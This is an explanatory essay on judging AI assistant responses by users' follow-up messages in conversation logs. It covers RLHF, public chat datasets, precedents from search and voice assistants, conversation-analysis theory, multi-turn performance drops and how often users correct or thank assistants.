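# Judging an AI assistant's response by what the user says next

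## Conversation logs and the usual ways of judging a response

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model that people talk to. After the assistant responds to a request, the person often writes again to ask for a change, point out a mistake, rephrase the question, say thank you, or move on to something else. These later messages are evidence about the earlier responses. Someone who writes "that's wrong" has judged the last answer knowing what they wanted from it.

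Developers need judgements of this kind to measure how good an assistant is and to train it. They have mostly got them from paid raters who compare responses and from other language models. Users' conversations with assistants accumulate in enormous numbers, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that developers typically throw them away.

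### How a log stores a conversation

A conversation log is a stored record of real exchanges between users and a model. Each message is one turn, and the user and assistant alternate turns.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord about a heater that broke on Monday. Response 1 is long and gives the day as Sunday, and the user writes "Make it shorter". Response 2 is short but still gives the day as Sunday, and the user writes "Thanks, now a text to my neighbour". Response 3, the text, is fine and doesn't mention a day, but the user then writes "It broke on Monday, not Sunday".

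Kleine Buening and colleagues split such a conversation into overlapping triples (x, y, o). The history x is everything up to and including the user's latest request, y is the assistant's response, and o is the follow-up message, which is the user's next message. The landlord conversation yields three triples.

| History x | Response y | Follow-up message o |
|---|---|---|
| The request for an email | Long email, wrong day | "Make it shorter" |
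| All of the above | Short email, wrong day | "Thanks, now a text to my neighbour" |
| All of the above | Text to the neighbour, no day | "It broke on Monday, not Sunday" |

Each history contains the previous one, so x grows as the conversation goes on. In practice, researchers trim long histories. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, kept only the last five messages of these and got around 50,000 triples from 14,000 real conversations.

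The cutting mechanically pairs each message with the response just before it, so the last row puts a complaint about Sunday next to a text that doesn't mention any day.

### Training on the judgement of raters

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given the history x, it assigns a probability to each possible response y. Training changes those probabilities, which requires some measure of which responses are good. Nobody can write down a formula for a good email to a landlord, for example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this kind of difficulty as the reason developers use people's preferences as a stand-in.

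The standard procedure, which shares its name with the textbook, starts from a model that can already produce text. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human rater marks the better one. The result is a preference pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score r(x, y) that fits the raters' choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the usual formula:

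P(y₁ is better than y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the first is one half; if the first leads by 2 points, it is about 88 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this probability, so the reward model learns which of two responses people prefer, not whether either is good. In the last stage, the policy produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A limited number of human choices thus shapes responses to prompts that no rater saw.

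The people who rate responses are usually not the people who asked the questions. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes whose preferences its model follows. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Hired labelers wrote example answers and picked the better outputs, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who also settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

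A labeler comparing two emails to a landlord about a broken heater can check the day against the user's request and catch the mistake, quite possibly more reliably than the user does. But because the labeler isn't the tenant, they have to guess whether this user would prefer a long email or a short one, which the user made clear in the next message.

Preference data is also expensive and awkward to collect. According to the textbook, the responses that people compare should come from the model being trained, so the data becomes outdated as the model changes.

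### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and LLM judges

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives through a control made for it, such as a thumbs-up button. Implicit feedback is evidence about a response in what the user says or does next, when no one has asked for a rating. By this definition, even a complaint like "that's wrong" is implicit, because the user wrote it to get a better answer rather than to give a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use the word this way in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and say they study such messages because asking for direct feedback can disrupt users.

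Papers differ in what they call "explicit" and "implicit" feedback, which makes them confusing to compare. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) call "that's wrong" an explicit cue and keep "implicit" for subtler cues, such as a user going on to the next question. Despite the different terms, the papers study much the same messages, which they sort into kinds such as rephrased requests, corrections and thanks.

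A cheaper substitute for human raters, and one that doesn't tire, is the LLM judge, a language model that developers ask to rate or compare responses. Many published results on assistants rely on one. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer longer responses regardless of quality, a bias that would favour the email the landlord's tenant wanted shortened. They argue that feedback from real users is less prone to such distortions because it is based on something a person wrote. That is fair, but both they and Liu and colleagues prompt a language model to find the feedback in the logs, so the data still depends on how a model interprets the user's words.

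### The two public logs

The companies with the most conversations rarely release them, so most published studies use two collections that academic researchers built by running free chat services.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023. Visitors to their website could talk to a single model, two anonymous models picked at random, or two models they chose. The two-model modes belong to Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on which answer is better. Liu and colleagues describe the whole log as coming from the Arena, but it also includes the single-model chats. When two models answered at once, a complaint in one model's conversation may well be about the other model's answer.

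The site's default was Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, while GPT-4 accounts for 7,304. About half of the log therefore records how people reacted to one open model, and Zheng and colleagues called the performance of open models lacklustre compared with commercial ones. They also warn that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new systems, and that scripts seem to have produced some clusters of near-identical prompts. The release contains no preference labels, so any evidence about the quality of a response has to come from the text of the conversations.

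For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered users free access to OpenAI's models in return for their transcripts. Users had to accept a data agreement but didn't need an account. The public release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 through April 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in about 76 percent of them and versions of GPT-4 in the rest. The service recorded each request and response separately, so Zhao and colleagues reconstructed which ones belonged to the same conversation by matching the text, IP addresses and browser details.

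People also used the two services differently. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 62 percent opened with a request for writing help and 7 percent with a request about code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software were the largest group of topics. Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Neither log has a follow-up message for every response. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counted 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 1,498,473 responses and the same number of user messages. Every conversation therefore ends on a response that the user didn't answer. That leaves about 721,000 responses, or 48 percent, with a follow-up message. The same calculation for WildChat, with 2,639,415 responses, gives 61 percent. For the rest, there is no way to tell from the log whether the user left satisfied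 or gave up.

The age of the logs matters more each year. The newest model in the first WildChat release is a GPT-4 preview from January 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period and uses only the data from before September 2024. Better models make different mistakes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect users to ask for more, and to ask more naturally, as models improve. How often people corrected Vicuna is therefore a poor guide to how often they correct a current assistant. Training on the logs has the added problem that users were reacting to some other model's responses. Liu and colleagues note the lack of logs for newer models, and had to use a stronger model to rewrite weaker models' answers.

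### Search engines, voice assistants and a chatbot that asked for help

The idea of learning from what users do next is older than language models. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, observed that people rarely agree to rate search results, while every search automatically leaves a record of clicks. Joachims stored each search as a triplet (q, r, c): the query, the ranking on the screen, and the links the user clicked. Joachims used the clicks to infer preference pairs between links rather than to prove that a page was relevant, because nobody clicks on links they never scrolled down to see. Someone who clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 probably preferred link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

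Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested how far clicks can be trusted as evidence of relevance. They tracked students' eyes as they used Google and, for some, secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole page. Clicks followed relevance, but students also favoured results placed higher on the page, even over more relevant ones they had looked at. A user who thanks the assistant for an email with the wrong day in it may be trusting the assistant in a similar way.

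The closest precedent for using follow-up messages to judge a response is using reworded searches to judge search results. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) reasoned that when a person searches, rewords the query and then clicks on a page, they would have liked to see that page the first time. Human judges agreed with this inferred preference 84.5 percent of the time when the earlier search had drawn no clicks, almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.4 percent). When the earlier search had drawn a click, agreement fell to 68 percent. A second attempt is therefore strong evidence that the first failed if the user chose nothing from the first, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

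Amazon's researchers applied this to the voice assistant Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alexa transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons" and finds nothing, and some customers try again with "play imagine dragons". The system searched three months of logs from millions of customers for rewordings that tended to succeed, then substituted them automatically when the failing request came up again. In live tests, this cut the failure rate for such requests by more than 30 percent. A request counted as successful as long as there was no sign of failure, such as the customer interrupting with "stop".

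Park, Li and colleagues (2020) used users' rewordings to retrain the component that interprets requests in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*. If the second wording worked, they treated its interpretation as correct for the first wording too. On 2,000 requests, the retrained component did better than the old one in 367 cases and worse in 196, with most of the others tied. The method suits commands, which usually have one right interpretation, better than tasks like writing an email to a landlord, which has many acceptable versions.

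*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment: Feed Yourself, Chatbot!* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended this research to open-ended conversation. Its chatbot made small talk with crowdworkers and estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. The replies were far more informative than the bot's own confidence. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples used the replies to identify 84 percent of the bad turns, and 84 percent of the turns it flagged were bad. The best method based on the bot's uncertainty flagged nearly every turn, and 39 percent of those were bad.

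When the partner's satisfaction seemed low, the bot asked, "What should I have said instead?", and was later trained to predict the answer. When it seemed high, the bot was trained on the partner's own message as an example of good conversation. When the bot started with 20,000 examples of human small talk, adding both kinds of new data raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3 to 39.7 percent. When it started with 131,000 examples, the gain was only 1.6 points. Training the bot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 percent, even when Hancock and colleagues kept only the replies that seemed to have pleased the partner.

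Copying the partner worked in small talk because both sides have the same role. Hancock and colleagues doubted that it would work where the bot and the person have different roles, and an assistant has little to gain from learning to write user requests like "Make it shorter". The user's reaction is still useful, and later methods use it to score the earlier response or to work out what a better one would have been.

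## Why a response has to be judged within its conversation

A rater who sees only the response lacks the earlier turns, which establish what the request meant, and the later turns, which show what the user wanted and whether they understood the response and could use it. People tend to call both "context", but the assistant had only the earlier turns when it wrote the response.

### What the earlier turns add

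In the landlord conversation, the user's second message is just "Make it shorter", and the assistant replies with a short, polite email that says the heater broke on Sunday. A rater who sees only these two messages would find nothing wrong, because the user gave the correct day, Monday, in the first request.

The opposite happens one turn later. The user asks for "a text to my neighbour" and the assistant writes one about a broken heater. Judged against that request alone, the heater looks made up, but anyone who has read the earlier turns can see that the text should be about it.

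Recent models still give answers that would be fine in some other conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how models handle long conversations, includes a task about pet safety. Grok 4.5 accounted for the user's cat and the fact that lilies are toxic to cats, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to them. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an out-of-date price after several revisions.

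*Context Does Matter* (2024) found that crowdworkers rated responses more positively when they saw less of the earlier dialogue, which makes sense if many faults are conflicts with something the user said before. Seeing the whole dialogue made them agree more about whether a response was relevant, but not about whether it was useful. Showing them only the user's first message produced ratings about as consistent as showing them the full dialogue. In the landlord conversation, the first message contains the correct day.

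### What the later turns add

Even a rater who has read everything up to the response has to guess at things only the user knows. Suppose the first email had been blunt and demanded a repair within 24 hours. A rater might well mark it down as rude, and would be wrong if the user then wrote "Perfect, he ignored my two polite ones".

Researchers who study human conversation have relied on this kind of evidence for decades. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn Taking for Conversation*, pointed out that people who take turns at talk have to show each other how they understood what came before. If A asks a question and B answers it, B shows that they took A's words as a question. An analyst can then use B's answer to work out what A's turn amounted to in that conversation, instead of relying on their own reading. Sacks and colleagues called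 this a "proof procedure", now usually known as the next-turn proof procedure, and saw it as an advantage of studying conversation over studying literary and other texts.

B's understanding may be mistaken, in which case A can correct it in the next turn. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, quote a real exchange in which one person asks who evaluates a property, and the other answers that the surveyor for the building society does. The first person replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The answer was sensible given how the question was worded, and nobody who read only those two turns would object to it.

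A user's follow-up message often serves the same purpose as that third turn. The response shows how the assistant interpreted the request, and the user then either lets that interpretation stand or corrects it.

Clark and Schaefer developed a fuller theory of how this works, which they checked against a large collection of recorded British conversations. On their account, saying something isn't enough to contribute it to a conversation. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner then has to accept it by giving evidence of having understood. The two are aiming for what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion: both believe that the partner has understood the speaker well enough for current purposes. The partner's evidence can take five forms, roughly from weakest to strongest:

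- continuing to pay attention
- starting on a relevant next contribution
- acknowledging, with a nod or an "uh huh"
- demonstrating the understanding, for example with a paraphrase
- repeating the words exactly

People in a conversation can tell only afterwards that a contribution is complete, because the speaker may still object to how the listener understood it. The answer about the surveyor seemed to settle the question until the next turn reopened it.

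"Thanks, now a text to my neighbour" combines an acknowledgement with a relevant next request. By Clark and Schaefer's standard, that is decent evidence that the user understood the short email and took it as an answer to their request, but it is very weak evidence that the email was correct. People can understand each other well enough for their current purposes and still leave a mistake uncorrected, as the user does here until a turn later. Clark and Schaefer argued that acceptance shows understanding, not that it shows approval of the content.

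### Where a chatbot differs from a conversation partner

The comparison with human talk is most accurate when the user still needs something. A tenant who doesn't yet have a usable email has the same reason to correct a misunderstanding as the person asking about the property, and usually does so the same way, by saying what they meant.

Other parts of the theory carry over less well. Sacks and colleagues argued that conversation gives people a built-in reason to listen, apart from interest or politeness. Anyone who may want to speak next has to follow the current turn to its end, to find out whether the speaker is addressing them and when they can start. Someone using a chatbot doesn't have to, because they get a finished text, which they can skim or copy without reading, and they can reply whenever they want.

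Users who type to an assistant can't nod along or murmur "Monday" to correct "Sunday" as the word is said. Clark and Schaefer noted that people who communicate through computer terminals can't use the precise timing of speech in this way. Small problems that a listener would have settled on the spot therefore either lead to a follow-up message or never appear in the log.

A user can also close a chat window mid-conversation without being rude, unlike someone who walks away from another person. This is one reason a conversation that stops is hard to interpret. When people talk to each other, continued attention is at least weak evidence of understanding, but a conversation log doesn't record attention.

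Users don't have to acknowledge an assistant's response, and people often don't acknowledge each other's. In one count that Clark and Schaefer cite, 41 percent of answers to questions got an explicit response such as "m". A lack of thanks is therefore poor evidence against a response. A correction deserves more weight, because it takes effort to write and users probably wouldn't bother unless they cared about the answer.

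### How a follow-up message changes ratings

If later turns contain information that raters lack, showing them the follow-up message should change their ratings and ideally improve them. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested this on 100 exchanges from conversations about which film to watch. In each, a user asked for a recommendation and got one. Some raters saw only the request and the response, while others also saw the user's next message.

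Three of 84 crowdworkers scored each exchange on four qualities from 0 to 100, as did GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. Siro and colleagues compared these scores with two experts' separate ratings of how satisfied the user was. The table gives the crowdworkers' median scores and the correlation of each group's scores with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The first number in each cell is without the follow-up message and the second is with it.

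| Quality | Crowdworkers' median score | Crowdworkers' correlation with experts | GPT-3.5's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.52 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Interestingness | 37 → 50 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| Quality of explanation | 25 → 22 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

The biggest fall is in usefulness. Without the follow-up message, crowdworkers scored usefulness much as they scored relevance, presumably because they had little else to judge by. The message let them see when a well-chosen film was no help because the user had already watched it or disliked something else about it. Their usefulness scores also moved closer to the experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction, which is the study's best evidence that the message made ratings more accurate as well as different. This evidence isn't conclusive,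 since the sample was only 100 exchanges and the experts, like the crowdworkers, were judging conversations they hadn't taken part in.

GPT-3.5's scores, however, moved further from the experts' on all four qualities when it was given the user's follow-up message. Siro and colleagues suggest that the model struggled when the user's reaction conflicted with what it had learned about the films. The result may well not hold for newer LLM judges, but it shows that adding the message to a judge's prompt doesn't always improve the judgement.

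Siro and colleagues also report that the follow-up message helped crowdworkers agree with each other when a request was vague or complicated. I put less weight on this claim.

 

They took the half of the exchanges on which workers had disagreed most and counted how many moved into the half with more agreement once workers saw the user's reaction. Depending on the quality, 18 to 25 out of about 50 did. If they split each condition at its own median, chance alone would put about 25 there. Agreement across all 100 exchanges fell for three of the four qualities.

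### Requests that arrive in pieces

Judging responses one at a time also hides how badly models can do when a user spreads a request over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into small pieces. One maths problem becomes a conversation that opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

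Laban and colleagues tested 15 models with a user simulator, a language model that played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. They ran the simulation ten times for each instruction and compared the results with giving the model everything at once. Performance fell by 39 percent on average, even though the assistant could try again each time a new piece arrived. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

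Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The score a model reached in its best tenth of runs fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts. Splitting a request over just two messages was enough to cause this. The second landlord email makes a similar error when it repeats "Sunday" from the first, although in that case the user had given the right day from the start.

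Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The effect of splitting a request depended on the model and the task, and the models that did best with complete instructions didn't necessarily hold up best when the request was split. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models access to a document search and split up factual questions. The quality of the answers fell by 11.7 percent on average.

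Laban and colleagues say these conversations, which all used simulated users, don't represent how people talk to assistants. They expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the task required and stayed on topic. But few people state their requirements one fact at a time.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough and that the problem is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, lend this some support. They trained small open models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request, and the models recovered 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

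Li and colleagues also tested how a model's earlier responses affect its later ones. They took finished conversations, replaced earlier responses with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the last message again. Replacing all of them raised the final score by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked 237 conversations in which splitting the request had hurt the result, and replaced one response at a time. In 64 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of these improvements could have been chance, since they tried replacing every response, but in a check on one model the edits still helped more than running the conversation again. A response can therefore do harm that appears only several turns later, and a rater who stops reading at that response will miss it.

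### What the assistant could have known

Siro and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often gave a low relevance score to a film recommendation that fitted the request if the user disliked the film, and a high score to one that didn't fit if the user liked it. This seems unfair, because the recommender couldn't have known how the user would react. One might conclude that raters should judge a response only on what the assistant could know when it wrote it, and shouldn't see the follow-up message at all.

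This objection is right about blame, but a response can turn out badly without anyone having made a bad choice. The landlord's long email was a poor result for a user who wanted a short one, but hardly a blameworthy choice, because the user hadn't mentioned length. Getting the day wrong was both a poor result and a blameworthy choice, since the first message gave the day. The short email was a blameworthy choice even when the user was thanking the assistant for it.

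The user's follow-up message is good evidence of how well a response worked. It can also help show whether the assistant was at fault, when it points to a mistake that was already visible in the conversation. For example, "It broke on Monday, not Sunday" prompts a rater to check which day the user gave in the first request. It would be sensible to ask human raters about relevance before showing them the user's reaction, and about usefulness afterwards. The crowdworkers' correlations with the experts also support this arrangement.

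Responses to incomplete requests are harder to judge. An assistant told only that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight can't know how many snowballs he wants, but it can tell that the number is missing and ask. Guessing is a poor choice here even if the guess is right, so not knowing the number only partly excuses a wrong guess.

Training needs a verdict on the choice, because the policy has to pick a response y from the history x alone and never sees the follow-up message o in advance. But what makes a response a good choice is how well it tends to turn out. If u(x, y, o) is how well the response served a user, judged with the follow-up message in view, the value of choosing y is the average

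V(x, y) = E[ u(x, y, o) ]

over the users who might send x and the messages they might write next.

Suppose 100 tenants send the same first request, all get the long email, and 70 ask for a shorter one. Together, those 70 replies are strong evidence that a short email is the better default, though no single reply proves that the assistant chose badly for that tenant. A rater couldn't have worked this out from the request, but a model can learn it by training on the replies. What an assistant "could have known" therefore changes with training, and a developer who threw out every unforeseeable complaint would prevent the model from learning what users usually want. Even "I've already watched that" is informative in large numbers, because famous films will get that reply more often than obscure ones.

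So training needs many examples of poor results, but it doesn't need to establish blame in each one. Averaging works only with enough examples. Two users rarely send the same history, so the model has to generalise across similar requests, and with too few it may learn from bad luck. One tenant's "Make it shorter" could teach it to cut emails that other tenants wanted in full. The scores also have to reflect how well the response served the user. The tenant who wrote "Thanks" under an email with the wrong day would wrongly raise the average.

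## What users say next, and how often it is feedback

Averaging over many users' reactions works only if developers can find the reactions. A follow-up message may be a complaint, a thank-you, or a new request unrelated to the last response. Published estimates of how often users give feedback range from about an eighth of multi-turn conversations to almost every message late in a long conversation.

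### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count part of a user's message as feedback if it refers to the assistant's last response. They divide feedback into four negative categories and one positive category. For their 2024 paper, one of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of these, 223 were in English and inoffensive, and 77 of those contained feedback, with 101 pieces in all. The table gives the number in each category, with examples that the landlord's tenant might have written.

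| Category | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I need to tell my landlord that the heater broke" (the same request in other words) | 37 |
| Correction with a fix | "It broke on Monday, not Sunday" | 18 |
| Correction without a fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure he has to pay for it?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A user who rephrases a request ignores the response and starts over, so only someone who has read the earlier turns can tell that the message is feedback. Requests for clarification are the most ambiguous. The user asks for something they expected the response to contain, which suggests that the response was on the right track but incomplete. One example in the annotator instructions is "Can you provide a code solution for this?", which could equally be the next step in a conversation that is going well.

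The negative categories come from an earlier scheme that also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because nothing in such a message shows that there was an error. The tenant's "Thanks, now a text to my neighbour", in reply to an email with the wrong day, would therefore count as positive.

### Messages that aren't feedback

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled every turn, so they also needed classes for messages that continue a conversation normally. They built on Clark and Schaefer's theory of how people establish that they have understood each other. Their scheme sorts users' messages into three groups:

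- The user tries to fix a misunderstanding, by correcting it ("Just give me the story, nothing else"), rewording the request, or starting again in a new session.
- The user tries to clear up something uncertain, as in "What did you mean by that?"
- The user moves the conversation forward, for example by acknowledging the response, asking for more, or making the next request.

Liu and colleagues match most of these classes to the five categories above, and say that the remaining two, follow-ups and ordinary next turns, aren't feedback. But the two groups disagree about what a follow-up is. Shaikh and colleagues count "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, and as a sign that the user and the assistant understand each other. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of feedback, because it implies that the first plot wasn't fully satisfactory. The tenant's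 "Make it shorter" could be classed as either a follow-up or feedback.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages by how satisfied the user seems, and treats a relevant follow-up question as engagement, a positive sign. A request for more detail can therefore count as a complaint, a normal next step or positive feedback, depending on the paper.

Research on coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as reply, uses a narrower definition. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Luna look for "pushback", meaning a reaction against the agent's work or claims. This excludes requests for an explanation, the next step after a finished task, and information the agent could not have had. A question still counts if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made.

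By this definition, "I've already watched that" is not pushback against a film recommendation if the user hadn't previously said they'd seen the film, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues would probably count it as negative. The narrower definition is better for finding an agent's mistakes, but it leaves out complaints the agent couldn't have foreseen, which are useful in training.

### Why the counts differ so much

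Liu and colleagues labelled the later user messages in 109 conversations, using their broad definition of feedback. They found feedback in 85 of the 86 WildChat messages from the fifth turn on, but *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports it in only 12.8 percent of multi-turn WildChat conversations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a count from current systems, using logs from software developers who work with coding agents. The table compares these and other counts.

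| Study | Log | Unit | Labeller | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Multi-turn conversations | Human | 35% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | WildChat | Multi-turn conversations | Language model | 48.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | WildChat | Multi-turn conversations | Language model | 12.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | WildChat | Follow-up messages in 34 conversations | Human | 92% |
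| Shaikh and colleagues, 2025 | WildChat and Bing Chat | Users' messages | Language model | 23% (corrected or reworded requests) |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | WildChat | Follow-up messages | Language model | 18% |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2026 | SWE-chat | Messages to a coding agent | Language model | 46% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of feedback. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and 82 percent didn't explicitly express any feedback. Liu and colleagues' 92 percent is for the same log and also counts messages rather than conversations, but they count requests for something the response lacked as feedback.

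Papers also disagree about how many follow-up messages are new requests. Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 86 percent of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous response, or about 70 percent of all follow-up messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that only 36.4 percent of later messages in WildChat and another collection made sense on their own. Part of the difference arises because a message can depend on earlier turns without being about the last response. Huang and colleagues also limited their sample to certain subjects, such as maths, coding and creative writing.

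The 92 percent also comes from an unusual sample. At least 29 of the 34 conversations had four or more user messages, whereas WildChat conversations average about 2.5. The 86 late messages come from at most 29 people's sessions, and a few users who kept asking for changes could account for many of them. The other 75 conversations Liu and colleagues labelled, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, are no better for estimating how common feedback is, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in them.

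The rate of feedback for the same users can also be much higher when counted per conversation than per message. If each follow-up message independently has an 18 percent chance of being feedback, a conversation with three follow-ups has a 1 − 0.82³ = 45 percent chance of containing feedback.

This calculation wrongly assumes that complaints are independent of each other. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues estimated a 12 percent chance that a user starts out by trying to fix a misunderstanding, rising to 30 percent when the user's previous message had done the same. This clustering lowers the share of conversations with any feedback and concentrates feedback in the troubled ones. It also helps explain why late messages are so often complaints, since users who got what they wanted have mostly left by then.

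A language model that looks for feedback misses some of it and also flags passages that aren't feedback. The detector that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 34.5 percent of the 334,319 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, almost exactly the share their annotator found by hand in the small sample. But the detector was wrong about more than half of the passages it flagged in that sample. The two shares agree partly because its false positives offset the feedback it missed.

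### What a current log shows

Most of these figures describe people talking to models from 2023 and early 2024. As of September 2026, Baumann and colleagues' log covers almost 18,000 coding sessions and 229,000 user prompts. About 69 percent of the data is from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5 percent of turns.

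A language model that rated whole sessions gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50 out of 100 for success, so the 46 percent doesn't mean that half of the agents' work was useless. Developers often know exactly what they want and steer the agent towards it, and they can see when a program fails to run. These developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they are probably more experienced with agents than most users. The 46 percent is good evidence that better models haven't made corrections rare, but it isn't good evidence of how often people correct a general assistant.

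Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2024 that feedback becomes more common as models improve. They compared LMSYS-Chat-1M with conversations that Hancock and colleagues collected for their chatbot in 2019. A sample of 100 of the older conversations contained 11 pieces of negative feedback, while the hand-labelled LMSYS conversations contained about 41 per 100. Users may well expect more from better models. But the people talking to the older chatbot were crowdworkers making small talk, and they had less reason to correct it than someone who needs working code.

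### Why complaints outnumber praise

In the full LMSYS log, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector found about 15 pieces of negative feedback for every positive one. The ratio was about 10 to 1 in the hand count and about 17 to 1 in Peng and colleagues' count for WildChat. The usual explanation is that users have more to gain from complaining, which can get them a better answer, than from saying thanks. For example, once the tenant has an email with the right day in it, they can send it and close the window without replying.

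However, the categories exaggerate the imbalance. Of the 92 negative cases in the hand count, 61 were rephrased requests or requests for clarification. The other 31 openly corrected the response, while 9 messages praised it, a ratio of a little over 3 to 1. Peng and colleagues got a lower ratio once they counted relevant follow-up questions as positive, along with some neutral messages that appeared near praise in the same conversation. Their figures imply that roughly 55,000 of their 186,000 labelled responses then had a positive label. Praise is rare, but the measured rate of satisfaction depends on what researchers count as a sign of it.

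### What silence and leaving can mean

A user who says nothing about an error hasn't necessarily accepted it. In the 100 small-talk conversations from 2019, annotators found 48 errors, most of which drew no complaint. Some users don't notice a mistake, and others don't care enough to mention it.

People who leave after one response are more often satisfied than people who write again. In the pilot study for *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that asks people to report on their own use of language models, 61.5 percent of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt. Participants reported a failure in 30 percent of these conversations, compared with 12 percent of those that ended after one exchange. Leaving is therefore modest evidence of success. But these figures also imply that about a fifth of failures happened in conversations with no follow-up, where the log contains no complaint to detect.

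A long conversation can still be a good one. One participant wrote 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that the model was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

Some users end a session and retry their request in a new one. Among people with more than one WildChat session, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7 percent of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. A developer who treats each session separately sees only that the first one ended. Developers can find some of these failures by linking each user's sessions, much as Radlinski and Joachims linked reworded searches.

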